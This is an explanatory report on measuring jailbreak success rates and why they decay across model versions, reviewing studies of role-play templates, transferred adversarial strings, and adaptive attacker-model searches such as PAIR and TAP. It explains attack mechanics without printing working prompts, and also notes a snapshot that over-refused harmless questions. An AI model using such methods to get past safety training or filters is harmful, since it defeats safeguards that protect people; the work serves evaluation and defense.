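# Why published jailbreak and defense results decay as model versions change

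## What a jailbreak success rate measures

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or spreading lies to ruin a colleague's reputation. Many companies also add filters, which are separate programs that screen the user's input and the model's output. A jailbreak is an input meant to get help from a model that its safety training or these filters should block. Some jailbreaks put the request in a role-play, disguise it as a programming exercise, or add a string of odd characters found by computer search. Researchers call an attack static if they reuse a fixed prompt or template on every model, and adaptive if they search for it or adjust it against the particular model or defense they want to beat.

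*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts jailbreak defenses into six stages: the model's training; an input guard that blocks suspicious prompts; a change to the prompt before it reaches the model, such as added safety instructions; an intervention inside the model during generation; a revision of the finished answer; and an output guard that blocks harmful answers.

Papers on attacks and papers on defenses mostly report the same number, the attack success rate (ASR):

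ASR = requests on which the attack succeeded ÷ requests tested

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the name "success rate" is misleading, because the rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that were reached, not the share of attacks that worked. An attacker who needs thirty prompts to get one harmful answer can still score a full success on that request.

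Jailbreak success rates often decay, meaning that a published result later fails to hold or can no longer be checked. One group might report a 40% success rate for a new attack, and a year later another group might get 12% or 58%, or get no response from the model at all. Decay can have several unrelated causes, which are easier to tell apart once the success rate is broken into its components.

### One experiment on 100 requests

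In a hypothetical experiment, a research group writes 100 harmful requests and puts each one inside the same role-play template. It sends each prompt once to a company's model, then asks a second language model to judge whether each answer really helps with the harmful request. The second model passes 40 of the answers, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%.

The target is the company's model together with its filters and system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text). The second model is the judge, which decides whether an answer counts as a success. A person, a trained classifier or a simple rule can also serve as the judge.

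The group reaches the target through an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves it, and must send a model name with each prompt. That name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can later point at a different snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a single snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, however, undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 also refer to one fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates on August 6 and October 7 to chat-latest, an alias for whatever model ChatGPT currently offers. If a paper gives only "chat-latest" as its target, with no date, readers can't tell which model it tested.

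Now let the group go back to its original set-up seven times and change one thing each time. All the counts are made up.

| What changes | Original setting | New setting | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request set | 20 of the 100 requests are mild | 20 severe requests replace the mild ones | 26 |
| Attack | one role-play template | a reworded template of the same kind | 31 |
| Attempt budget | one try per request | up to five tries per request | 62 |
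| Snapshot | the March version | the September version | 12 |
| Filters | output guard on | output guard off | 55 |
| Sampling settings | the provider's default | less random answers | 36 |
| Judge | language model that checks for real help | rule that passes any answer without a stock refusal phrase | 58 |

In the first row, the success rate falls from 40% to 26% because 20 severe requests replace the 20 mild ones, while the attack and the model stay the same. The template worked on 18 of the mild requests but works on only 4 of the severe ones. It works on 22 of the other 80 in both cases.

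The wording in the second row succeeds less often, but it also shows that the original figure is incomplete. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a single ASR describes one configuration of an attack, while a defender has to worry about every request on which some variant succeeds. If 9 of the 31 successes are on requests where the first wording failed, the two wordings together succeed on 49 requests, which can't be worked out from the 40% and 31% rates alone.

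The attempt budget is the number of tries an attack gets on a request before it counts as having failed. When that number is more than one, papers use the name ASR for two different calculations. Suppose the group runs all five tries on each of the 100 requests, 200 of the 500 answers pass, and 62 requests have at least one success. The ASR is still 40% when averaged over answers, but it is 62% when counted by request.

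Sampling settings matter because a language model normally picks each next word at random, favoring more probable words. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. Experimenters cannot always reuse the temperature from an older paper. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for custom temperature values.

For the last row, the group rescores the 100 answers it already has without querying the target again, and 18 change from failure to success. These could be answers that ramble, or that play along with the role-play but give nothing useful.

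*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) groups most of these settings into three factors that together determine the ASR on a given set of requests: how the evaluator scores, how the experimenters set up the attack, and how they configure the target. The longer list of seven settings is more useful for tracing decay, since a snapshot and a filter can change on different days and for different reasons. Two options for each setting make 128 possible experiments, and the result of any one could appear in an abstract as "the success rate of the attack".

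Groups run their tests through a harness, which is software that runs attacks, targets and judges under fixed settings. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the benchmark. The benchmark defines the tasks, data and scoring metric, and the harness carries out the measurement. Two groups can therefore use the same benchmark and still differ in most rows of the table.

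The group can also measure a baseline by sending the same 100 requests without the template. If 6 of those get harmful help, the template does not account for the whole 40% ASR. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on this comparison. It calls the unaltered version the seed prompt and the altered version the attack prompt, and it reports how much the share of safe answers falls from one to the other. In the example, that share falls from 94% to 60%, a drop of 34 percentage points.

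The other number is the effect of a defense. If the group adds an input guard and the ASR drops from 40% to 10%, it can correctly report a cut of 30 percentage points or of three quarters. Both figures depend on two ASRs, so a change in either ASR can change the result. A guard that blocks every prompt would bring the ASR to zero, so a defense result means little without a measure of how well the defended model still handles ordinary requests.

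### Four things that all get called decay

Chouldechova and colleagues call a statement like "On that day, 40 of these 100 requests succeeded" descriptive, and contrast it with the wider claims that people draw from it, such as that the template works on this company's models, that it beats a rival attack, or that the guard removes most of the danger. Only the wider claims can decay, because the descriptive statement stays true whatever happens later. If a second group tries the template a year later and gets 12%, there are at least four possible explanations for that result.

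*The target really changed.* The company may have trained a new snapshot that resists role-play, or put a stricter filter in front of the old one. In either case, the 40% was accurate only for the old target. The model's name may stay the same through such a change. Anthropic promises in its guide that the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay fixed for each model ID, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally with small effects on behavior. According to OpenAI's changelog for September 25, 2026, the company fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced that fix, but a provider can also change what an endpoint serves without telling users, which is called a silent update.

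*The measuring procedure changed.* The second group may have used a stricter judge, fewer tries or harder requests, and the target model could be identical. In the invented experiment, replacing the keyword rule with the language-model judge lowers the success rate from 58% to 40% on the same answers. A reader who sees only the two percentages could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

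Once a provider shuts down a hosted model, outsiders can no longer check a published jailbreak success rate by running the attack on that model again. Providers first announce the retirement, which is called deprecation, and then set a shutdown date, from which the model is no longer available. OpenAI's notice of August 26, 2026 for four speech-transcription models set the shutdown for February 26, 2027. OpenAI's *List models* documents a field in which programs can read a model's shutdown date once the company has set one. Open-weight models mostly avoid this problem because anyone can download, keep and run their parameters. However, a rerun can still fail if the judge was a hosted model that has since been shut down, or if the researchers never released their prompts.

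*The first test was too weak to support the claim.* In this case, nothing has changed since the first test. If the 100 requests are treated as a random sample, with one try each, a measured rate of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not fix a mismatch between test and claim, which is the more serious weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs meaningfully: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and the numbers must be valid measurements of them. A paper that compares its own attack's 62% with five tries to a rival's 45% with one try breaks the first condition. A paper that relies on the keyword rule may well break the second. Testing a guard only on old static attacks creates a similar problem, because the result gives little reason to expect the guard to stop an attacker who studies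 it. Later work that overturns such claims looks like decay, although the claims lacked proper support when they were published.

The four often occur together. If the second group used both the September snapshot and its own judge, the two results don't show how much each change contributed to the drop from 40% to 12%. Separating the effects requires running one of the mixed cases, such as the new snapshot with the old judge, and that requires both the old judge and a record of how the first group used it.

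### Rerunning an experiment and testing its claim

Scientists check each other's results in two ways, called reproducibility and replicability, but the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes that some fields use the two words in opposite senses. This report uses the Academies' definitions. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each using its own data. *Stability is Stable* (2023) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, had the terms the other way round in 2016 and has since moved closer to the Academies' usage.

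For jailbreaks, the strict form of the first kind of check is a matched-setting reproduction, which reruns the experiment with the original paper's model, data, attack settings and judge. In the invented experiment, that means using the same 100 requests, template and judge, with one try per request, default sampling, and the March snapshot behind its old filters. A count of 37 or 43 would not be a concern, because the model samples new answers on each run.

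A replication tests the claim instead. The second group might write 100 new requests and its own role-play template and try them on this year's models. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, argue that a study is a replication if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, whether or not it closely follows the original procedure. This definition suits jailbreak papers because applying it requires the reader to state the original claim. For example, the 12% success rate on the September snapshot counts against the paper if it claimed that role-play gets past this company's safety training in general, but has no bearing if it claimed only that its template works on the March snapshot.

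Decay affects the two kinds of check differently. After a model is shut down, anyone without a copy can no longer reproduce the result in a matched setting. General claims can still be replicated on newer models, but neither kind of check can then test a claim about the retired model itself. A target that changes while keeping the same name is more confusing. The second group believes it is reproducing the paper, gets 12%, and reports a failed reproduction, when it has run a new experiment on a different target.

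A rerun with a changed procedure is also no longer a reproduction. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls a result robust if it holds under a different analysis of the same data, and rescoring saved answers with another judge tests for robustness. Some change of procedure is normal and even welcome in a replication, but it becomes a problem when the original and replicated ASRs differ, because a stricter judge and a safer model both lower the ASR.

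Reproducing a result does not reveal whether the original test was weak. If the original group used the keyword rule and got 58%, a careful rerun with the same rule on the same snapshot will give about 58% again, no matter how many of those answers were useless to an attacker. Detecting the weakness requires a new test of the claim, with a better judge or a harder attack.

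## Old attacks against new model versions

In 2023 the most popular jailbreak on the website Jailbreak Chat was AIM, a role-play template that asks the model to act as an amoral chatbot. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used AIM to ask the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 100 sensitive questions, and labeled every answer by hand. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions directly in March but only 31% in June. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, going from 100% to 96%.

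Part of GPT-4's drop came from the June snapshot being more cautious in general. When Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the AIM template, GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. Adding the template raised the answer rate by 57 percentage points in March and 26 in June. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June.

By the following year AIM had stopped working on both lines of models. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried it on 100 harmful requests against a November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and a January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4, and it failed every time. On Vicuna, an open-weight model, it succeeded on 90 of the 100. The requests and the judge were different from those of 2023, but those differences could hardly explain the drop from 96% to zero. The Vicuna result also shows that answers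 obtained with AIM could still satisfy this judge. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI patched the template because it was so popular.

### Why a fixed prompt stops working

Companies can train a new version to refuse prompts that have become public. Chao and colleagues expected their collection of jailbreak prompts to help with this training, and they shared it with leading AI companies before publishing it. Outsiders can't see a company's training data, so they have to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on published prompts.

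*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts that people share online against several snapshots of GPT-3.5. The prompts worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 snapshots. On the November 2023 snapshot, about 71% of the prompts from the larger online communities had success rates below 10%, including the ones that had worked best before. When the researchers put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the failed prompts, the model still refused to answer, so it was apparently refusing the template. Training on known templates or a filter that recognizes them would explain this, and either would be less effective against new templates.

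Some early evidence for the same idea is weaker than it looks. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of a jailbreak prompt called DAN. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts, and the older ones succeeded less often. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI blocking patterns it had learned to recognize. But the study compared prompts of different ages instead of tracking one prompt over time, so the older prompts may have been less effective from the start.

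New filters can also stop an old prompt before it reaches the model. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) tried two attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol that fill a very long prompt with 256 examples of harmful exchanges. OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts under its cybersecurity and biology policies. He and Li correctly recorded a 0% success rate for both attacks, but that figure reflects the filters and doesn't show how the model itself would have responded.

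Disclosure speeds up this decay. He and Li reported their attack to the model providers and began working with them on countermeasures, as security researchers commonly do. A published attack is therefore often the one the company has had the most time and reason to fix.

An old attack can also score lower on a new version even if the company has done nothing to block it. Researchers usually try many forms of an attack and publish the one that did best on the model they tested, and the best score is partly luck. If a group tries ten templates on 100 requests each, and every template has a true success rate of 40%, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will average between 47% and 48%. If the group publishes the highest rate, a careful rerun on the same snapshot will probably produce a rate closer to 40%.

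Luck of this kind seems to have had little effect on He and Li's results. They ran their attack five times on each of three models, and the average rates were 91.6%, 79.2% and 68.4%, close to the 86%, 80% and 72% in their main results. Their data does show another form of selection, in which an attack suits one model version particularly well. They tested four variants of the attack on Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same 50 requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

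| Variant of the attack | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary chat | 68% | 16% |
| One model, tool calls | 72% | 66% |
| With a helper model, ordinary chat | 80% | 20% |
| With a helper model, tool calls | 70% | 80% |

The four variants are hard to tell apart on Gemini 3 Pro with only 50 requests. A group working when that model was the newest would probably have published the variant that scored 80%, which fell to 20% one version later. He and Li already had results for both versions, and for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and chose the last variant for their main tests because it did well most consistently. Most papers cover fewer versions, so their readers can't tell whether an attack resembles the third row or the fourth.

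### Reruns on OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024

One of the sharpest recorded drops in attack success involves GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search for strings of odd characters that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The search requires access to the model's internals, so to attack a closed model, researchers run it on an open-weight model and reuse the strings it finds. They call this a transfer attack.

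Chao and colleagues found attack strings on Vicuna and tried them on OpenAI's models, where they worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4. After the team released the strings, the success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5%. The paper dates these tests to June 5, 2024, about two months after the benchmark's first version. Since GPT-4 had started at 4%, nearly all of the drop must have been on GPT-3.5.

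This is stronger evidence than most because the same group sent the same strings for the same requests, with the model's randomness set as low as possible. The result is also odd because the benchmark's listed targets are dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay the same. Chao and colleagues call safety patches the likely cause but could not confirm this. They also give one rounded figure for the GPT models together, so the size of the drop on GPT-3.5 is approximate.

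Comparing numbers from different papers is much less reliable. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, all using requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. The rate was 88% in a 2023 paper, 68%, 43% and 33% in three papers from 2024, and 23.7% in one from 2025. The rates fell in order of publication even though the model's weights never changed. *Sockpuppetting* suggests that randomness in the search is the likely reason for the spread. Chao and colleagues got 3% on the chat version of the same model, and they think their harder requests and stricter judge explain most of the gap between their GCG results and earlier ones.

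A fair comparison needs one group to run the same attack on both versions. *JailbreakRadar* and *AmpleGCG*, both from 2024, did this for the June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI switched the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from the older snapshot to the newer one on February 16, 2024 (Liu, Cong and colleagues, *Robustness Over Time*, 2026), while *JailbreakRadar* was retesting a set of attacks every two weeks. From that date, every attack on GPT-3.5 became less successful except PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the attack succeeds. On GPT-4, which did not switch snapshots that day, only two attacks became less successful, and only slightly.

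*AmpleGCG* (2024) found a change in the opposite direction, with ordinary GCG strings succeeding on 6% of requests against the June 2023 snapshot and 12% against the January 2024 one. Both rates are low and the difference may be noise, but the results give no sign that the newer snapshot resisted GCG better. An update can make a model safer against some attacks but not others.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) also tested several snapshots of GPT-3.5. Hand-written jailbreaks became less effective as OpenAI updated the model, while an attack that wrote new prompts for each snapshot kept a success rate above 80%. The author had expected this, reasoning that people can write only so many prompts by hand and that a company can blacklist them.

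### Reruns on models from 2025 and 2026

He and Li's attack, JARC, uses the same steps on every target. In May 2026 they tested it on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench, another standard set. JARC had a mean success rate of 80.7% across the three models, compared with 37.5% for the best of four older attacks.

After disclosing the attack, they ran all five again on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The table compares those results with those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI model in the original test. GPT-4 judged the AdvBench answers, and HarmBench's own classifier judged the rest.

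| Attack | AdvBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | AdvBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | HarmBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | HarmBench, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARC | 86% | 38% | 73% | 41.3% |
| PAIR | 0% | 0% | 30% | 3.8% |
| NINJA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Many-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PANDAS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four established attacks with zeros in the GPT-5.6 Sol columns had already scored zero on AdvBench with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same judge, so the new zeros alone don't show that the attacks stopped working on the newer model. Many-shot and PANDAS, the two attacks with very long prompts, had May averages above zero only because of the Google and Anthropic models, and the follow-up included no newer model from either company. Among the older attacks, only PAIR clearly declined, from 30% to 3.8% on HarmBench. A score of zero on 50 requests is also compatible with a true rate of up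 to about 7%.

JARC itself clearly got weaker. The success rate of the variant with a helper model, which had performed best in May, fell from 79.5% to about 39%. The rate of the variant that uses one model fell much less, from 34.5% to 27%. These rates are averaged over the two request sets, as He and Li do, and include their second AdvBench judge.

Selection would produce this pattern, since the top performer in May had more room to fall. So would countermeasures against the attack that He and Li had disclosed, or general improvements in the model. The one-model variant's success rate is also uncertain, because the two AdvBench judges put it at 8% and 50% on GPT-5.6 Sol. He and Li conclude only that JARC transfers partly to the newer model, which their data supports.

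Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced 11 published attacks in *JailMeter*, including role-play prompts, disguised requests and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They applied each attack to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models, arranged by release date. A single judge scored all the answers. Success rates generally fell on the newer models, most clearly within a single model family.

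The way the team made the prompts might explain the trend. The judge and the questions can't, because they stayed the same. When an attack needed a model to develop its prompts on, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, then sent the finished prompts to all 12 targets. The newest models therefore faced prompts developed on older or smaller ones. This is a good test of whether old prompts still work, but it probably understates how well the same methods could work if run afresh against a new model.

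Huang and colleagues also noticed that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the prompts. A low success rate can therefore mean a model is weak rather than safe. With 60 questions per attack, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between neighboring versions could be due to chance. Some attacks also scored far below the figures in their original papers, partly because the judge in this study was stricter.

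### Newer versions that were easier to jailbreak

Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement across successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models. For jailbreaks, they used three automated attacks, PAIR, GPTFuzz and TAP, with a fixed set of forbidden questions. They ran each test three times, had GPT-4 judge the answers, and measured how often each version refused.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, and its January 2024 successor was easier to jailbreak. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 resisted all three attacks better than any other version, but the next one, from April 2024, did worst of all against GPTFuzz. GPT-4o improved, and its November 2024 version was the strongest overall. The authors weren't surprised, because jailbreaks had become a major topic in AI safety that year.

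The results for Meta's open-weight Llama models were just as uneven. Among the smallest models, Llama 2 resisted all three attacks best, while Llama 3 did worst against GPTFuzz and TAP. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 resisted PAIR and TAP better than the original Llama did, but was weaker against GPTFuzz. Liu and colleagues report that Alibaba's newer Qwen models often failed to improve either, although that finding also covers tests of misclassification and hallucination.

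The Llama scores need some caution. Every version was scored as refusing nearly all the forbidden questions when the researchers asked them directly, even the original Llama, which Meta released without safety training for chat. The scoring probably counted confused or irrelevant answers as refusals. If so, the original model's apparent resistance to GPTFuzz may come partly from the same weakness that Huang and colleagues saw in small models.

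The reversal in GPT-3.5 is harder to dismiss and has a plausible explanation. The November 2023 snapshot was the best at resisting jailbreaks but the worst at ordinary classification. On one test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, it scored 19%, against 87% and 74% for the other two snapshots. It also refused to add 1 + 1 inside a known jailbreak template. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems from OpenAI may have caused both the stronger resistance and the worse classification. If OpenAI then changed the model in January to refuse fewer ordinary requests, some old attacks could have started working again. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but any company that tries to reduce needless refusals risks making old attacks work again.

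Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues seem to disagree about whether newer models are safer, but they tested different things. Huang and colleagues made their prompts once and reused them. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz search for prompts that work and, according to Liu and colleagues, use the target's answers to improve them. The simplest explanation for both results is that individual prompts go out of date faster than the methods that produce them. This is only a likely explanation, because the studies also used different models, questions and judges.

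### How many published results survive

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports numbers from 0DIN, a bug-bounty program that pays researchers who report jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI systems. The number of known jailbreaks that worked fell across three successive Anthropic models, from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

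Hall's counts come from 0DIN's own jailbreak catalog, which the company says it runs in full against every new model. The post doesn't give the size of the catalog, so the counts can't be turned into rates. It is also unclear whether the catalog grew between tests, whether all 91 jailbreaks were among the 130, how many tries each jailbreak got, and what 0DIN counted as success.

The figure for Fable 5 is also uncertain. Anthropic disabled the model on June 12, 2026, citing a US export-control directive, and Hall calls 11 a minimum because this cut the testing short. Elsewhere the post says that 0DIN got its run in before access ended. The company may have finished the catalog and lost only the chance to try new techniques, or it may never have tried some of the entries. 0DIN also markets a scanner that checks models against known jailbreaks, so it has a commercial reason to stress that old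 ones still work. A drop from 130 to 11 doesn't particularly help it make that case, so the direction of the trend is more believable than its exact size.

For comparisons that do report rates, dividing the later success rate by the earlier one shows how much of an attack's effect remained.

| Attack | Earlier and later target | Success rate | Share kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 78% to 31% | 40% | Chen and colleagues |
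| AIM | GPT-3.5, March and June 2023 | 100% to 96% | 96% | Chen and colleagues |
| GCG transfer | GPT-3.5, before and after release of the strings | 47% to about 5% | about 11% | Chao and colleagues |
| GCG transfer | GPT-3.5, June 2023 and January 2024 | 6% to 12% | 200% | *AmpleGCG* |
| PAIR, on HarmBench | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% to 3.8% | 13% | He and Li |
| JARC, average | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% to about 39% | 49% | He and Li |

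Success rates on the newer versions range from about a tenth of the original rate to double it. Averaging the six rows would be meaningless because they cover different lengths of time, and because PAIR writes new prompts for each target, unlike AIM or a saved set of GCG strings. All six rows are about OpenAI models, so the table provides no evidence about other companies' models.

No study in this group gives a survival rate for the jailbreak literature as a whole. To measure one, researchers would have to sample published attacks regardless of their fame or success, rerun each on its original target, and then run it on later versions with the same requests and judge. *Do Anything Now* comes closest for a collection of fixed prompts, but it sampled prompts from online communities, not papers, and tracked them across a single line of models. Huang and colleagues chose their 11 attacks to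 represent different types, so the share that still works wouldn't generalize to the hundreds they left out.

They would also need to decide what counts as survival. In *Do Anything Now*, the 71% of prompts that fell below a 10% success rate seem to have failed by most standards. But three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time on the same snapshot, and an attacker needs only one of them. JARC would count as surviving if the threshold were a third of its original effect, but not if it were half.

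Some of the apparent decay may also come from weaker reruns of the old attacks. Many of the newer scores come from papers that introduce a new attack and use old ones as baselines, which gives the researchers less reason to get the best results from the old attacks. In their main tests, He and Li gave PAIR a smaller search budget than its default to keep budgets similar across attacks, although they report that JARC stayed ahead when they tried larger budgets on some models. *Sockpuppetting* acknowledges that its version of GCG stops early when the search stalls, which may have lowered GCG's scores.

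The evidence suggests that fixed prompts often lose much of their effect when a company replaces the model, especially if the prompts are famous or researchers have reported them to the company. The losses are too uneven to predict a rate for any particular attack, and an old attack sometimes works again on a later version. A success rate from an earlier version is therefore poor evidence about the current rate, which could be higher or lower, and anyone who needs the current figure has to run the attack again.

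## Attacks that adapt to the new version

An attack paper usually supplies both the prompts that worked and the procedure that produced them. Running the old prompts on a new model shows only whether those prompts still work. Even if the model refuses all of them, an attacker may be able to find new ones by running the procedure again.

Most automated procedures follow the same loop. An attacker model, often one with its own safety training removed, writes a prompt for a harmful request. The target answers, a scorer rates how harmful the answer is, and the attacker model uses the answer and the rating to write its next prompt. The loop ends when an answer is rated harmful enough or the attempts run out. PAIR refines a prompt this way, while TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) branches into several candidates and drops the weak ones.

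A patch against a known prompt does little against this loop, because the attacker model can learn from the new version's refusals which wordings to drop. In the invented experiment, the role-play template went from 40 successes on the March snapshot to 12 on the September one. If the group let an attacker model rework the template against the September snapshot, it might get 35 successes. The group would need to compare that 35 with the result of the same search on the March snapshot, which might have been 60, because a search gets more tries than a single template.

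OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated searches with its latest attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is more impressive if the attacks came from a search against Astra than if they were saved from older models.

### Fresh attacks on three Claude models

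*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreak attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. H4RM3L, the static attack family, applies six fixed disguises and templates. PAP uses an attacker model to reword each request persuasively, but it makes only one attempt and doesn't use the target's answer. PAIR and TAP search for a prompt that works.

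A scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful.

| Attack family | Learns from the target's answers | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H4RM3L | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| PAP | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
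| PAIR (partial runs) | yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The comparison between H4RM3L and TAP is a little unfair to the static family, because each H4RM3L attempt is a single disguised prompt while each TAP attempt is a whole search. But H4RM3L succeeded only 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Even if each success was on a different request, it got through on about 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

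Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, success rates fell most for the attacks that ignore the target's answers. PAP's fell by 86% and H4RM3L's by 79%, while TAP's fell by 41%. The attacker model, requests and judges were the same for both targets, so this is fairly direct evidence that searches keep more of their success rate than fixed prompts do when the target model changes. 0DIN's count of known jailbreaks that still worked fell by a similar proportion between the same two models.

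Fable 5.1 doesn't fit this pattern. It was the newest of the three models and had the highest combined rate. Most of its drop in resistance from Fable 5 was against PAP, which doesn't search. With 15,652 attempts on each model, chance can't explain the difference.

Switching attacker models might explain part of the change in success rates. Franco attacked the two earlier models with a version of Qwen3-32B. For Fable 5.1, tested some months later, Franco used a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B because the older attacker was no longer the strongest available. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the rates about equally, yet PAP's rate rose far more than TAP's. A better attacker also shouldn't succeed less often, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Rerunning Fable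 5 with the newer attacker would show how much the switch mattered, but Franco hasn't done so.

The ranking also depends on how many judges have to agree. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

Some of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It returned a non-empty answer to 56% of the PAP and TAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's stayed far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Each model answered a different set of prompts, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that if a company makes a model answer more often, an old search may start working again even though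 its success rate among answered attempts hasn't changed much.

The totals combine topics where success rates rose sharply with topics where they fell sharply. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any topic in the study. A paper that tested only one of these topics could therefore conclude that the attacks had stopped working or that they worked well, depending on the topic.

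### When the target improves and the attacker doesn't

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of attacker model matters. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models so they would act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used PAIR, TAP, PAP and the multi-turn attack Crescendo on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and kept the best attack's result for each pair.

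As a measure of capability they took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, almost in a straight line. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The logit stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than one from 50% to 55%. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line for each target, and the median line, which leaves out four early Llama models, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Putting some round scores into that line gives these success rates:

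| Target's exam score | Attacker scores 60% | Attacker scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 83% |
| 60% | 31% | 71% |
| 70% | 17% | 54% |
| 80% | 8% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

The right-hand column extrapolates, because the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%.

If the target improves from 60% to 80% and the attacker stays at 60%, the predicted success rate falls from 31% to 8%, even if nobody has patched anything. An adaptive attack can therefore decay much as a fixed prompt does if researchers keep rerunning it with the attacker model from the original paper. Earlier papers often used Vicuna-13b or Mixtral-8x7b as the attacker, and today's targets are far more capable than either. A low success rate from such a rerun is little evidence of how an attacker with a current model would perform.

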